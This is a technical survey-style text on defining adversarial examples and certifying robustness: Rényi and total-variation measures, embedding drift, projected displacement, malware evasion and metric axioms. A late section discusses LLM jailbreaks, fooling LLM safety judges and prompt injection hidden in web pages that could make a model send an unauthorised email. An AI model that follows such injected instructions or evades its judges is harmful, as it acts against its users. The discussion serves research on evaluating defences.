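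In the 2019 paper, Pinot and colleagues want D to suit the task, to be easy to compute, and to be strong, meaning that robustness under D implies robustness under many other measures. They consider total variation the most natural choice for classification but hard to compute. They therefore work with Rényi divergence,

D_λ(p, q) = 1/(λ − 1) · ln Σᵢ qᵢ (pᵢ/qᵢ)^λ.

Rényi divergence approaches KL divergence as λ falls to 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio pᵢ/qᵢ as λ grows. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), it rises from 0.368 near λ = 1 to 0.495 at λ = 2, and approaches 0.588 as λ grows further. An upper bound on Rényi divergence implies one on total variation. By their formula, a divergence of 0.368 allows a total variation of at most 0.42, and the actual total variation for this pair is 0.40. The reverse doesn't hold, since the last row of the table has a total variation of 0.10 but an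 infinite KL divergence.

Adding noise to the input makes a classifier robust in this sense because it turns x and x′ into two overlapping distributions of images. The network processes both in the same way, which can't increase the total variation distance between them. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and x′ is at an L2 distance a from x, the total variation distance between the outputs is at most 2Φ(a/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and a = 0.5, this bound is 0.38, however sensitive the network is.

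With total variation, δ also limits how much an allowed change can alter the probability of any set of labels, so the probability of a wrong label can rise by at most δ. In the 2021 paper, Pinot and colleagues conclude that accuracy under attack is at most δ below ordinary accuracy. Someone who can accept losing 5 percentage points can therefore set δ to 0.05. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports over 82% accuracy on unaltered images and a guaranteed 45% against L2 changes of up to 0.5. Its pixel values run from −1 to 1, so this limit corresponds to 0.25 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

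The 2019 paper has a looser guarantee. It limits the loss of accuracy to 1 − A·e^(−δ), where A is the average of e^(−H) and H is the entropy of the output, a measure of its uncertainty. If every output is (0.9, 0.1), this allows a loss of 28 percentage points even when δ is 0 and the attack can't change the output.

Pinot and colleagues also tested noise against actual attacks in their 2019 paper. With σ = 0.5, a network labelled 58.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under an L∞ attack, compared with 45.6% for the early defence by Madry and colleagues. But an undefended network still labelled 38.4% correctly under the same attack, while RobustBench lists 0% for an undefended network at nearly the same perturbation limit, so the attack was probably weak. Pinot and colleagues expect lower figures if the attacker averages over many more than 80 samples of the noise.

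### The link to differential privacy

Differential privacy uses a similar condition. A program that computes statistics from a database is differentially private if changing one person's record barely changes the distribution of its results. More exactly, for any two databases that differ in one record, no set of results is more than e^δ times as likely for one as for the other. With δ = 0.1, changing one person's record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely.

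This limits the Rényi divergence between the two distributions as λ goes to infinity. Rényi differential privacy is more general, allowing other values of λ and any metric on the inputs. In *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) claim that it is equivalent to robustness with γ = 0, except on inputs that have probability zero. Defenders can therefore use methods from privacy research, and several noise-based defences already do.

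The two formulas are equivalent, but x usually stands for different things in them. In privacy, x is a database of many people, while in robustness it is a single image being classified. A classifier can be robust to small changes in that image and still reveal information about its training images.

### Embeddings as outputs

Vision foundation models such as CLIP and DINO v2 turn an image into an embedding for other programs to use. Their developers don't know what those programs will do, so they have no labels to compare. Since the embeddings usually have length 1, cosine dissimilarity is an obvious choice of d_Y.

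Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, study how far an image's embedding moves under ordinary edits, such as JPEG compression at different quality settings. They want a single number for the spread of all the edited versions, with five properties:

- It lies between 0 and 1, and higher values mean less robustness.
- It never falls when the range of edits grows.
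- It is 0 if every version has the same embedding.
- It is 1 if the embeddings of some of the versions add up to zero, as they do when they point evenly in all directions.
- It stays the same if we rotate all the embeddings together.

A measure based on cosine similarity fails the fourth requirement. It is (1 − cos θ)/2 for the two versions with the lowest cosine, so it reaches 1 only if two vectors point in opposite directions. Three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other add up to zero, so the measure should be 1, but every pair has a cosine of −0.5, which gives 0.75. Half the largest Euclidean distance is the square root of the cosine measure, here 0.87, so it fails too. Liu and colleagues propose the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings, which they call DivergenceRadius. In this example it is 1.

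This failure matters less for adversarial examples because the two-measure definition compares the original output with one altered output at a time, so it doesn't need to summarise the spread of three or more outputs. Liu and colleagues kept the cosine measure in their experiments because none of the edits spread the embeddings that widely.

They tested six models with nine kinds of edit. For one version of CLIP, JPEG compression produced an average DivergenceRadius of 0.084 on ImageNet, and the accuracy of a classifier built on the embeddings fell from 68.4% to 65.1%. Defocus blur produced an average of 0.108, and accuracy fell to 60.1%. Two embeddings on opposite sides of a ball with radius 0.108 have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, so a seemingly negligible change in the embedding can accompany an 8-percentage-point loss in accuracy.

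For each kind of edit, accuracy fell roughly linearly as DivergenceRadius rose, and a line fitted to half the data predicted the rest well. A developer could choose δ by setting the lowest acceptable accuracy and reading the matching radius off the line, which would apply only to that classifier and that kind of edit. In Liu and colleagues' figures for the CLIP classifier, glass blur reduced accuracy by 9.4 points, more than defocus blur did, although they say that defocus blur, which spread the embeddings most, also reduced accuracy most.

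An attacker can also look for small changes to the embedding that have large effects. Suppose CLIP gives an image the label with the nearest text embedding, and the image is at 0 degrees, "cat" at 40 and "dog" at −41. Turning the image's embedding by 1 degree toward "dog" changes the label, with a cosine dissimilarity of only 0.00015. Turning it by 30 degrees toward "cat" leaves the label unchanged, with a dissimilarity of 0.134. Any δ low enough to include the harmful change also includes the harmless one, because the label depends on the direction of the turn.

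### Choosing δ and judging harm

Whatever the output, δ should be larger than the differences between acceptable answers. Michel notes that professional translators may follow slightly different conventions, so two good translations of the same sentence can differ. If δ is smaller than the typical difference between good translations, a correct paraphrase counts as a failure.

Human ratings can help set a threshold only if they cover both good and bad cases. In the test with French sentences, 90% of the pairs that people rated 4 or 5 had a chrF similarity above 0.78, so a threshold of 0.78 would accept most pairs with the same meaning. To know whether it is strict enough, we would also need to know what share of pairs with different meanings score above 0.78. Setting δ likewise requires ratings of both good and bad translations, because δ should separate translations that people accept from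 ones they reject.

Even a threshold that matches people's ratings of similarity may not reflect how much harm an error does. Michel mentions a system that translated "good morning" as "attack them". If the reference is "good morning", neither "hello" nor "attack them" shares a word with it, so a score that counts shared words would be equally low for both. Translating "2 tablets" as "20 tablets" on a medicine label could kill someone, but it would barely lower such a score.

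One alternative is to count only changes that alter some important property of the output. In *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023), an attack succeeds only if a classifier puts the new translation in a different class from the old one. Successful attacks changed the translation more than attacks did overall, often altering its general meaning. But the classifier can also make mistakes. In another of the paper's tests, the old and new translations were more alike than in the other tests, yet the classifier assigned the wrong class to the new one. The attack had mainly fooled the classifier, not the translation system. The choice of classes also limits which errors count. For example, a classifier that sorts texts by topic would put both versions of the medicine label in the same class.

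## Measures fitted to the task, and definitions without a measure

Noise added to a photograph of a rose hip can have the same L∞ size as a change that turns it into a photograph of something else, so an L∞ threshold must allow both changes or neither. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) proposes an input measure, projected displacement, that uses labelled training images to tell such changes apart. It is large when a change moves an image toward images with a different correct label.

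### Projected displacement

In the exact version, a direction u from x is unsafe if moving far enough along it leads to an input with a different correct label. Let g(x, u) be the distance to the first such change of label. The measure is

d_X(x, x′) = the largest value of max(0, (x′ − x) · u) / g(x, u) over all unsafe directions u.

The dot product is how far the change moves along u, and dividing by g turns this into a fraction of the distance to the border. If x′ has a different correct label from x, it lies beyond the first border in its own direction, so its displacement exceeds 1. A threshold of 1 therefore guarantees that x′ has the same correct label as x. But computing g requires the correct label of every input, which is as hard as the task itself.

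Muthukumar and colleagues approximate it with 50 varied training images from each class. For every chosen image z whose label differs from that of x, they treat the direction from x to z as unsafe and use half the distance to z as g. This gives

d_X(x, x′) = the largest value of max(0, 2(x′ − x) · (z − x) / ‖z − x‖²) over all such z.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each x has 49,950 of these images. Half the distance is a rule of thumb; using the full distance would give z itself a displacement of 1 in its own direction, and a near-copy of z could pass as similar to x.

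Rearranging the formula shows that the displacement is at most 1 exactly when x′ is at least as close to x as to every z in Euclidean distance. The neighbourhood therefore excludes every chosen image of another class but can still contain other images of those classes.

### Direction, position and symmetry

Suppose that each input has two coordinates, that a = (0, 0), b = (0, 4) and c = (2, 6) are cats, and that the only chosen image of another class is a dog at z = (4, 0).

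| Change | Displacement | Reverse change | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| a to b | 0 | b to a | 1 |
| b to c | 0 | c to b | 0.4 |
| a to c | 1 | c to a | 1.6 |

The measure is anisotropic, meaning that the direction of a change matters as well as its length. From a, moving 4 units up has a displacement of 0, while moving 4 units right reaches the dog and has a displacement of 2. The measure is also local, because the same change can have different displacements at different inputs. Moving 4 units down has a displacement of 1 from b but 0 from a.

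This measure is not symmetric, since moving from b to a brings the image closer to the dog and moving from a to b does not. It also breaks the triangle inequality, because the displacements from a to b and from b to c add up to 0, while the displacement from a to c is 1. So it isn't a pseudometric. But it is zero between any input and itself, which is all the two-measure definition requires here.

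Attacks can still use the measure easily. Each z rules out one side of a flat boundary, so the neighbourhood is convex. The displacement also grows in proportion to the change, so an attack that reaches a displacement of 2 can get back to 1 by halving the change. Perceptual measures such as DreamSim have neither property.

### How well it separates safe from unsafe changes

Muthukumar and colleagues tested 30 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and snow, at five strengths on 5,000 ImageNet photographs each. They treated the corruptions as safe changes, and replacing a photograph with one from another class as unsafe. Many corruptions had an average L∞ size as large as that of the unsafe changes. With either projected displacement or DreamSim, a threshold could exclude the unsafe changes and keep most of the corruptions.

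They also give values for a single photograph of a lionfish. The L2 values are rescaled.

| Change | L∞ | L2 | Projected displacement | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To another class | 0.90 | 0.40 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Defocus blur | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 0.26 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
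| Snow | 0.82 | 0.38 | 2.53 | 0.53 |

All 19 corruptions from one standard set scored at least half as high as the unsafe change under L∞, compared with 8 under both L2 and DreamSim and 3 under projected displacement. But with a threshold of 1, projected displacement still excludes 5 of the 19, including the brighter picture, which presumably still shows a lionfish.

This test is easy because replacing a whole photograph is a very large change. It also favours projected displacement, which takes its unsafe directions from the same kind of difference between photographs. A harder test would use the digits that Tramèr and colleagues turned into other digits by changing a few pixels.

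One can also adapt the measure to a task. If only the object in a photograph matters, a mask can leave the background out of the calculation. In one example, this reduced the displacement of a background change from 1.4 to 0 and raised that of a change to the object from 0.68 to 1.78. Another version accounts for how similar the classes are. It counts a change from a foxhound toward a wolfhound as larger than a comparable change toward a fire engine, which allows a classifier to be less stable between the two breeds of dog.

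### Defining adversarial examples by intent

Projected displacement still requires an original input, but many real attackers don't start from one. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt a 2017 OpenAI blog post's definition of an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. This definition doesn't compare the input with another, so it needs no measure of input similarity.

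They want researchers to describe what a realistic attacker could do, and distinguish five cases:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A change that nobody can detect | none found |
| Any change that keeps the content | an illegal stream of a boxing match that must evade a copyright detector |
| Any input that doesn't arouse suspicion | a disguise that must get past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
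| Any input with the required content or function | spam or malware |
| Any input at all | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Viewers of the boxing match want the attack to succeed, so they will tolerate cropping or a thick border. Requiring a small Lp norm would needlessly rule out such changes. Gilmer and colleagues also examine the common example of a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. They point out that an attacker could more easily cover the sign or knock it over, and that the car must cope with missing signs anyway.

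To show how little an Lp defence may do against such attackers, they tested the MNIST network by Madry and colleagues, then the leading defence against L∞ changes of up to 0.3. They changed only background pixels, leaving the digit readable, and the network got every image wrong. In another attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle. Half of these attacks found an error within about six attempts.

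In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model makes a mistake. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs makes this attack easier. Goodfellow, a co-author, partly disagrees in the same paper. He argues that how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error can matter more than how many errors exist, and that the right balance depends on how often attackers are present.

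Intent alone is a poor test of whether an input belongs in an evaluation, because a car needs to handle a fallen stop sign whether an attacker or the wind knocked it down. Read literally, the definition also includes attempts that fail to fool the model. Gilmer and colleagues' list of attackers is more useful than the definition, because it specifies which inputs a defence has to withstand.

### Malware that must still work

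Malware shows why the distance from an original can be irrelevant. Its author controls the whole file and needs it to evade the detector and cause harm when it runs. If two files do both, the author has no reason to prefer the one with fewer changed bytes.

Gilmer and colleagues criticise two defences that assume an attacker changes only a few features of a random malicious file (a small L0 change). They find it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves this way, since they already write viruses that encrypt their harmful code and vary the routine that decrypts it. The number of changed features matters only if the changes burden the malware author in some way.

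A better test is to run each altered file in a virtual machine, as in the PDF attack that Wang and colleagues describe, and count only those that remain malicious. This checks the file's behaviour instead of its similarity to the original. The test can still be wrong, because a program that waits a week before doing harm would look harmless in a ten-minute run.

### Unrestricted adversarial examples

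For images, people can decide which inputs are valid. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which attackers may submit any image that unmistakably shows a bird or a bicycle, even if it resembles no other image. The judges on a human panel must all agree on which it shows, and an attack succeeds if the model confidently gives the other label.

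The model may also abstain, so it does not have to choose a label for every strange image. Because a model that always abstained would be useless, Brown and colleagues required defences to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly. Attackers would have full access to the model's code and parameters. A single confident mistake would break a defence, and the first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days would win half the prize money.

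These rules deal with label preservation directly, because the judges look at the altered image. If an Lp change turned a bird into a bicycle, the answer "bicycle" would not be counted as a mistake. The rules also cover rotations, new photographs and drawings, as long as the judges agree.

The drawback is that each attack needs human judges, so Brown and colleagues planned to limit each team to ten attacks a day. A program can try thousands of images against the model, but the panel can't judge each one during the search. Whether a defence survived 90 days would also depend on how many people attacked it and how skilled they were.

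### What a fixed measure makes possible

Certification is the hardest task to do without a measure, or at least without a mathematical description of the allowed inputs. A proof can cover every image within an L∞ distance of 0.1 from a given image, but nobody has a formula that describes all the images a panel would call a bird. Gilmer and colleagues concede that no obvious function determines whether a change preserves content.

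Results are also harder to compare, because two panels may disagree about an image. A defence that survives for a month may be stronger than one that fails after a day, or attackers may have put less effort into breaking it.

But a precise measure doesn't guarantee a reliable evaluation. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that seemed to work in their original tests but failed against later attacks. Finding the worst change within an Lp limit is hard in general, so a weak attack can make a weak defence look strong. They suggest instead testing models on kinds of content-preserving change that the developers left out of training. This test is easy to repeat, but passing it is only weak evidence that a model would withstand an attacker who invents another kind of change.

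*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that both the harm an attacker can do and how they do it depend on the domain and the attacker. A measure that makes results comparable across laboratories may therefore poorly describe the attack a particular system faces.

### Language models

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the move from image classifiers to large language models has made these problems worse. They say attacks on language models are harder to define, defend against and evaluate than Lp attacks, although researchers haven't solved the Lp problem either.

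Their main example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards. An image classifier's output should change if a cat is replaced with a dog, so researchers need to limit how much the image changes. But a language model should never give instructions for building explosives, so a jailbreak prompt need not resemble any other prompt. Some restriction is still necessary, because asking a model to repeat a harmful text that the attacker already has reveals no new weakness.

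Judging the output is also difficult. Early studies searched for particular phrases, and later ones mostly asked another language model whether the answer was harmful. Rando and colleagues list several problems with such judges:

- Many count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful.
- An attacker may be able to fool the judge as well as the model.
- A defence that filters outputs with a similar judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers that the judge misses.

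For image classifiers, programs that follow the gradient usually find stronger attacks than people do. But for language models, Rando and colleagues say, the best attacks often come from human experts. A failed automated attack on a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so researchers may be unable to repeat a test on the same system later.

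The argument is strong for jailbreaks but weaker for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model reads. Rando and colleagues list defining success as a challenge here, but they say the attacker's goal is often clear. If the goal is to make a model send an unauthorised email, one can check whether it did. The range of possible attacks is still very large.

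They also overstate how clear the older problem was. An Lp limit is precise, but the MNIST experiments showed that it can allow changes that alter the correct answer. Researchers could set similar limits for language models, for example by permitting only a prefix of fixed length. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend such narrow problems for scientific work. For practical security, they accept that demonstrating a harmful attack can be valuable even without an exact definition of harm.

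### Can the general definition include these cases?

Let A(x) be the set of inputs that an attacker may use in place of x, including x itself. We can set d_X(x, x′) to 0 if x′ is in A(x) and to infinity otherwise. Every finite threshold then gives the neighbourhood A(x), so this input measure is another way to write an admissibility constraint.

For malware, A(x) could contain every file that does the same harm as x when it runs. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, it could contain every image that the judges unanimously give the same label as x. If the model labels x correctly, it makes a mistake on any image in A(x) to which it gives the other label. To allow abstaining, we set d_Y to 1 between "bird" and "bicycle" and to 0 for every other pair. This breaks the triangle inequality, since "bird" and "bicycle" are both at distance 0 from "abstain", but the definition still works.

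Some jailbreaks also fit the definition. If x is a plain request that the model refuses and x′ is a disguised request for the same information, d_X can be 0 and d_Y can measure the change from refusal to compliance. But if the model answers the plain request, there is no refusal to compare with. We could make d_Y depend only on how harmful the second output is, but then a prompt could be an adversarial example for itself. It is simpler to test directly whether the output is harmful.

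Rando and colleagues include attackers who fine-tune a language model or remove parts of it. The measure d_X can't capture these changes to f because it only compares inputs. It also can't capture intent, because it gives the same value for an altered file whether someone altered it deliberately or by accident.

Where this method does work, it loses the information in a graded measure. We can no longer ask for the smallest successful change or plot how accuracy falls as ε grows. Adversarial gain has a denominator of zero for every allowed change. An attack program also has no gradient to follow back into the allowed set, because the definition doesn't distinguish forbidden inputs that are almost allowed from those that are far from it.

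Assigning a value of 0 or infinity also does not determine which inputs belong in A(x). A virtual machine, a panel of judges or a written rule must still decide that, and any two of them may disagree. Almost any rule about allowed replacements can be written in this form, so fitting the form is little evidence that a rule is good.

A mixed measure can recover some of what is lost. For malware, d_X could be infinite if the changed file no longer works, and otherwise equal the number of hours the attacker needs to make the change. A threshold of 20 hours would then describe an attacker who can spend at most 20 hours, and a defence that raised the time needed from 2 hours to 200 would count as an improvement even if it could not stop every attack.

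## Which results need the metric axioms

The definition of an adversarial example works with any of the measures discussed so far, but some proofs about robustness need a true metric. The table compares the measures. "Usable gradient" means an attack program can follow the measure's gradient to keep a change within the threshold. The last column ignores limits on the inputs, such as the range of pixel values.

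| Measure | Symmetric | Zero only for identical objects | Triangle inequality | Usable gradient | Same neighbourhood shape everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lp norm, p ≥ 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| L0 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 1 − SSIM | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| LPIPS | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual distance | yes | not guaranteed | yes | yes | no |
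| Share of people who see a difference | depends on the question | no | no | no | no |
| Edit distance | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cosine dissimilarity of text embeddings | yes | no | no | for the vectors, not the words | no |
| Share of missing words | no | no | no | no | no |
| KL divergence | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Total variation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Projected displacement | no | no | no | yes | no |
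| 0 for allowed replacements, otherwise infinity | depends on the rule | no | depends on the rule | no | no |

Whether a measure satisfies the metric axioms is a poor guide to how easy it is to use. L0 satisfies all four but has no useful gradient for an attack, while projected displacement violates three of them and is convenient for attacks.

### A metric with the same neighbourhoods

If a symmetric measure breaks the triangle inequality, there is always a metric with the same neighbourhoods. Let d be symmetric and non-negative, with d(x, x) = 0 for every x, and define

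m(x, x′) = 1 + d(x, x′) / (1 + d(x, x′)) if x ≠ x′, and m(x, x) = 0.

The fraction d/(1 + d) is at least 0 and below 1, so m is at least 1 and less than 2 for any two different inputs. Therefore m is non-negative and zero only for identical inputs, and it is symmetric because d is. For three different inputs a, b and c, m(a, b) + m(b, c) is at least 2, which is more than m(a, c), so the triangle inequality holds. It holds automatically if two of the three are the same.

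The neighbourhoods match because d/(1 + d) increases with d, so d(x, x′) ≤ ε exactly when m(x, x′) ≤ 1 + ε/(1 + ε). For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the pairwise cosine dissimilarities of 0.293, 0.293 and 1 become distances of 1.227, 1.227 and 1.5. A threshold of 0.3 becomes 1.231, and both thresholds include the pairs 45 degrees apart and exclude the pair 90 degrees apart. The metric m reproduces the neighbourhoods at every threshold, whereas the earlier metric with values 0, 1 and 2 did so at only one.

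But adding distances under m gives no useful bound, because any two nonzero distances add up to at least 2 and every distance is less than 2. Subtracting doesn't help either. Suppose a model gives the same answer everywhere within 1.5 of x, and we want to know how far around an input 1.227 from x the answer stays the same. Subtracting gives a radius of 0.273, but different inputs are always at least 1 apart, so that radius contains only the input itself.

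If d is asymmetric, the same formula gives a function that satisfies every axiom except symmetry. Symmetry is therefore the only axiom that restricts which inputs count as similar, and no formula can make an asymmetric d symmetric without changing the neighbourhoods. In the earlier spam example, the padded message counts as similar to the short advertisement but not the other way round, which is impossible under a metric with a single threshold. If we use the larger of the two dissimilarities, the padded message no longer counts as similar, so the definition excludes the attack. If we use the smaller one, deleting seven words out of ten counts as no change.

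Giving each input its own threshold would solve the problem for these two messages, but not in every case. Suppose a's only neighbour is b, b's only neighbour is c, and c's only neighbour is a. A metric would then need m(a, b) < m(a, c) < m(b, c) < m(a, b), which is impossible.

### Moving a certificate to a nearby input

Suppose a certificate proves that a model gives the same answer for every input within r of x. If y is at distance s from x, and s is less than r, the triangle inequality implies that the answer is also the same everywhere within r − s of y. Any input z in that smaller neighbourhood satisfies

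d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) ≤ s + (r − s) = r.

This argument doesn't use symmetry, so it would also work for driving distance with one-way streets.

The triangle inequality fails for cosine dissimilarity. A certificate with radius 1 covers every vector within 90 degrees of x. If y is 45 degrees from x, its dissimilarity from x is 0.293, and subtracting this from 1 would leave a radius of 0.707, or 73 degrees, around y. But a vector 73 degrees further from x than y is would be 118 degrees from x, outside the certificate. Only 45 degrees remain around y, which is a radius of 0.293.

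The remedy is to add or subtract the angles and convert the result back. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) has a formula that does this in one step. The paper guarantees that an L2 change to an image, up to a given limit, leaves the cosine similarity between the old and new feature vectors at no less than γ. If the original vector has similarity a to some target, such as the embedding of the correct answer, its similarity after the attack is at least

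γa − √((1 − γ²)(1 − a²)).

This is the cosine of the sum of the two angles. With γ = 0.9 and a = 0.8, it guarantees a similarity of at least 0.46. Adding the dissimilarities of 0.1 and 0.2 would wrongly give a bound of 0.7.

No such conversion exists for projected displacement. In the earlier example with three cats, the displacement was 0 from a to b and 0 from b to c, but 1 from a to c. A certificate around a with a threshold of 0.5 therefore gives no guarantee for b's neighbourhood, even though b is at displacement 0 from a.

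Certificates for nearest-prototype classifiers depend on the triangle inequality, as LipSim's does. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026), a paper on software agents that work with company data, proves one for learned distances that stretch some directions more than others. The same L2 change can then affect one distance more than another. If the nearest prototype is at distance 0.4 and a competitor is at 1.0, and a change of length t can alter the first distance by up to 2t and the second by up to t, the choice is safe for changes shorter than (1.0 − 0.4)/(2 + 1) = 0.2. Squared distances have no such fixed limit on how much a step can change them. A step of 0.1 away from a prototype raises the squared distance by 0.21 if the prototype was 1 away, but by 2.01 if it was 10 away.

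### Classes that are far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) use the triangle inequality to argue that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are more than 2ε apart, and the classifier gives every input the class of the nearest example. If an attacker moves x by at most ε to x′, then x′ is within ε of x and, by the triangle inequality, more than ε from every input from another class. So the classifier still gives x′ the label of x.

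Yang and colleagues state the theorem for gaps of at least 2ε, but a gap of exactly 2ε isn't enough. An input halfway between two classes can then be within ε of both, and any label it gets is wrong for one of the classes.

They measured the smallest L∞ distances between differently labelled images in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes). They left out a few duplicates and very noisy images.

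| Dataset | Usual ε | Gap needed (2ε) | Smallest gap within the training set | Smallest gap between test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the gaps are large enough at these thresholds. But other researchers have certified MNIST networks at ε = 0.4, which requires a gap of more than 0.8, and at least one pair of training images doesn't have a gap that large.

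A large gap between the images in a dataset also doesn't guarantee that altered images keep their labels. The MNIST gap is still large enough for the theorem at an L∞ limit of 0.3, yet Tramèr and colleagues' program changed people's answers for 21% of the digits it altered within that limit. The classifier in the theorem would give those digits their original labels and count as perfectly robust.

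Some measures that break the triangle inequality satisfy a weaker version,

d(a, c) ≤ C · (d(a, b) + d(b, c)),

with a constant C above 1. For squared Euclidean distance C is 2, and the same constant works for cosine dissimilarity and LPIPS because both are built from squared distances. The gap between classes must then exceed 2Cε. If x′ is within ε of x, and z is more than 2Cε from x, the inequality gives 2Cε < C · (ε + d(x′, z)), so z is more than ε from x′.

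The extra factor is needed because, under squared distance, a gap of more than 2ε between classes doesn't guarantee that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. For example, if ε = 1 and the classes are at 0 and 1.5 on a line, the gap is 2.25, which exceeds 2ε but not 4ε. An input at 0.75 has a squared distance of only 0.56 from each class, so no classifier can be accurate and robust at both. For projected displacement, no constant factor is large enough, because two displacements of 0 can combine to give a displacement of 1.

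Such a classifier exists if and only if no input lies in the neighbourhoods of two examples from different classes. This simpler condition uses none of the axioms. If it holds, we can label every neighbourhood with the class of its example without contradiction. The triangle inequality lets us check the condition by measuring distances between examples, instead of searching all possible inputs for an overlap.

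Even when a robust classifier exists, it can be hard to find from limited data. Suppose two classes fill the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4. Any boundary between 1 and 3 gives perfect accuracy, but for robustness at ε just below 1, the boundary must be almost exactly at 2. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) explains that a learner can locate such a boundary only if it sees examples near the edges of the classes.

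Yang and colleagues found that networks trained for robustness did much better on training images than on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise points to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

### Bounds on how fast the output changes

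The earlier Lipschitz bound rules out adversarial examples when Lε < δ. It requires that, for every pair of inputs,

d_Y(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · d_X(x, x′).

The argument from a Lipschitz bound needs none of the metric axioms, because it involves only one pair of inputs at a time. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed to satisfy such bounds, states the condition for two metric spaces, but the argument still works if both measures are asymmetric and break the triangle inequality. Multiplying the bounds for successive layers also requires no axioms, provided that each layer's input measure is the previous layer's output measure.

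Researchers often find L by using the gradient to bound the effect of very small input changes, then adding up many small steps to cover a large one. This requires the triangle inequality for the outputs. Suppose f(x) = x, with ordinary distance for inputs and squared distance for outputs. A step of 0.01 gives an output distance of 0.0001, which suggests L = 0.01, but going from 0 to 1 gives an output distance of 1, so L must be at least 1. The small steps also have to add up to the whole input distance, as they do along a straight line under a norm.

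For classifiers, the usual certificate relies on the margin, the difference between the highest score and the next highest. Suppose the margin is 0.6 and no score can change by more than 1.5 times the input dissimilarity. To change the label, an attacker has to lower the top score and raise another until they meet, which requires an input dissimilarity of at least 0.6/(2 × 1.5) = 0.2. The calculation requires only this bound on the scores, and no other property of the input measure. Most work nevertheless uses Lp norms, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes certified robustness as a guarantee "within a specified norm ball".

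A model can also be robust without any such bound. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the example of a classifier whose output switches abruptly halfway between two training inputs. It is robust at each input up to half the distance between them, but no L is large enough at the switch.

The output measure can be a quality score that isn't a distance. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) certifies networks that label every pixel of an image. It uses the network's Lipschitz bound L to turn a limit of ε on the input change into a limit of Lε on the change in output scores, then finds the worst value of a chosen quality score within that limit. The result may be too pessimistic, because some output changes within the limit can't be produced by any allowed change to the image.

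Two other recent certificates avoid the triangle inequality. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) covers classifiers that compare an image with a few labelled examples of each class, when an attacker may alter some of the examples. The method sorts the cosine dissimilarities and discards extreme ones. If the attacker can alter too many examples for discarding to be enough, the proof relies on cosine dissimilarity being between 0 and 2. For instance, altering one of five examples can change the average of all five dissimilarities by at most 2/5 = 0.4. A variant that limits the L2 size of the changes compares the embeddings by L2 distance so that it can use a Lipschitz bound.

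For text, *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) replaces the input measure with two lists of edits to a sentence: edits that preserve its meaning and edits that change it. A program computes the squared distance between the sentence's embeddings before and after each edit. The sentence passes if every meaning-preserving edit moves the embedding less than every meaning-changing edit does. For example, a sentence fails if replacing synonyms moves its embedding by up to 0.08 but inserting "not" moves it by only 0.05.

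Squared distance works in this test, even though it violates the triangle inequality, because the program only compares the values. The certificate covers only the listed edits, and someone has to sort them into the two lists correctly. Adding edits to either list can make the test harder to pass but never easier.

### Robustness at every input

Izza and Marques-Silva (2025), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that no classifier that takes continuous inputs and assigns at least two labels is robust at every input, however small ε is. They state this for Lp norms with p ≥ 1. Like the earlier argument about the cat and dog photographs, the result depends on connecting inputs with different labels by steps no larger than ε.

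The metric axioms don't determine whether a path of small steps connects two inputs. If all distinct inputs are at distance 1 from each other, all four axioms hold, but with ε = 0.5 no input has neighbours and every classifier is robust everywhere. Squared distance violates the triangle inequality but still allows a path of small steps between any two points on a line, so the impossibility result applies to it.

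### Learning with arbitrary sets of changes

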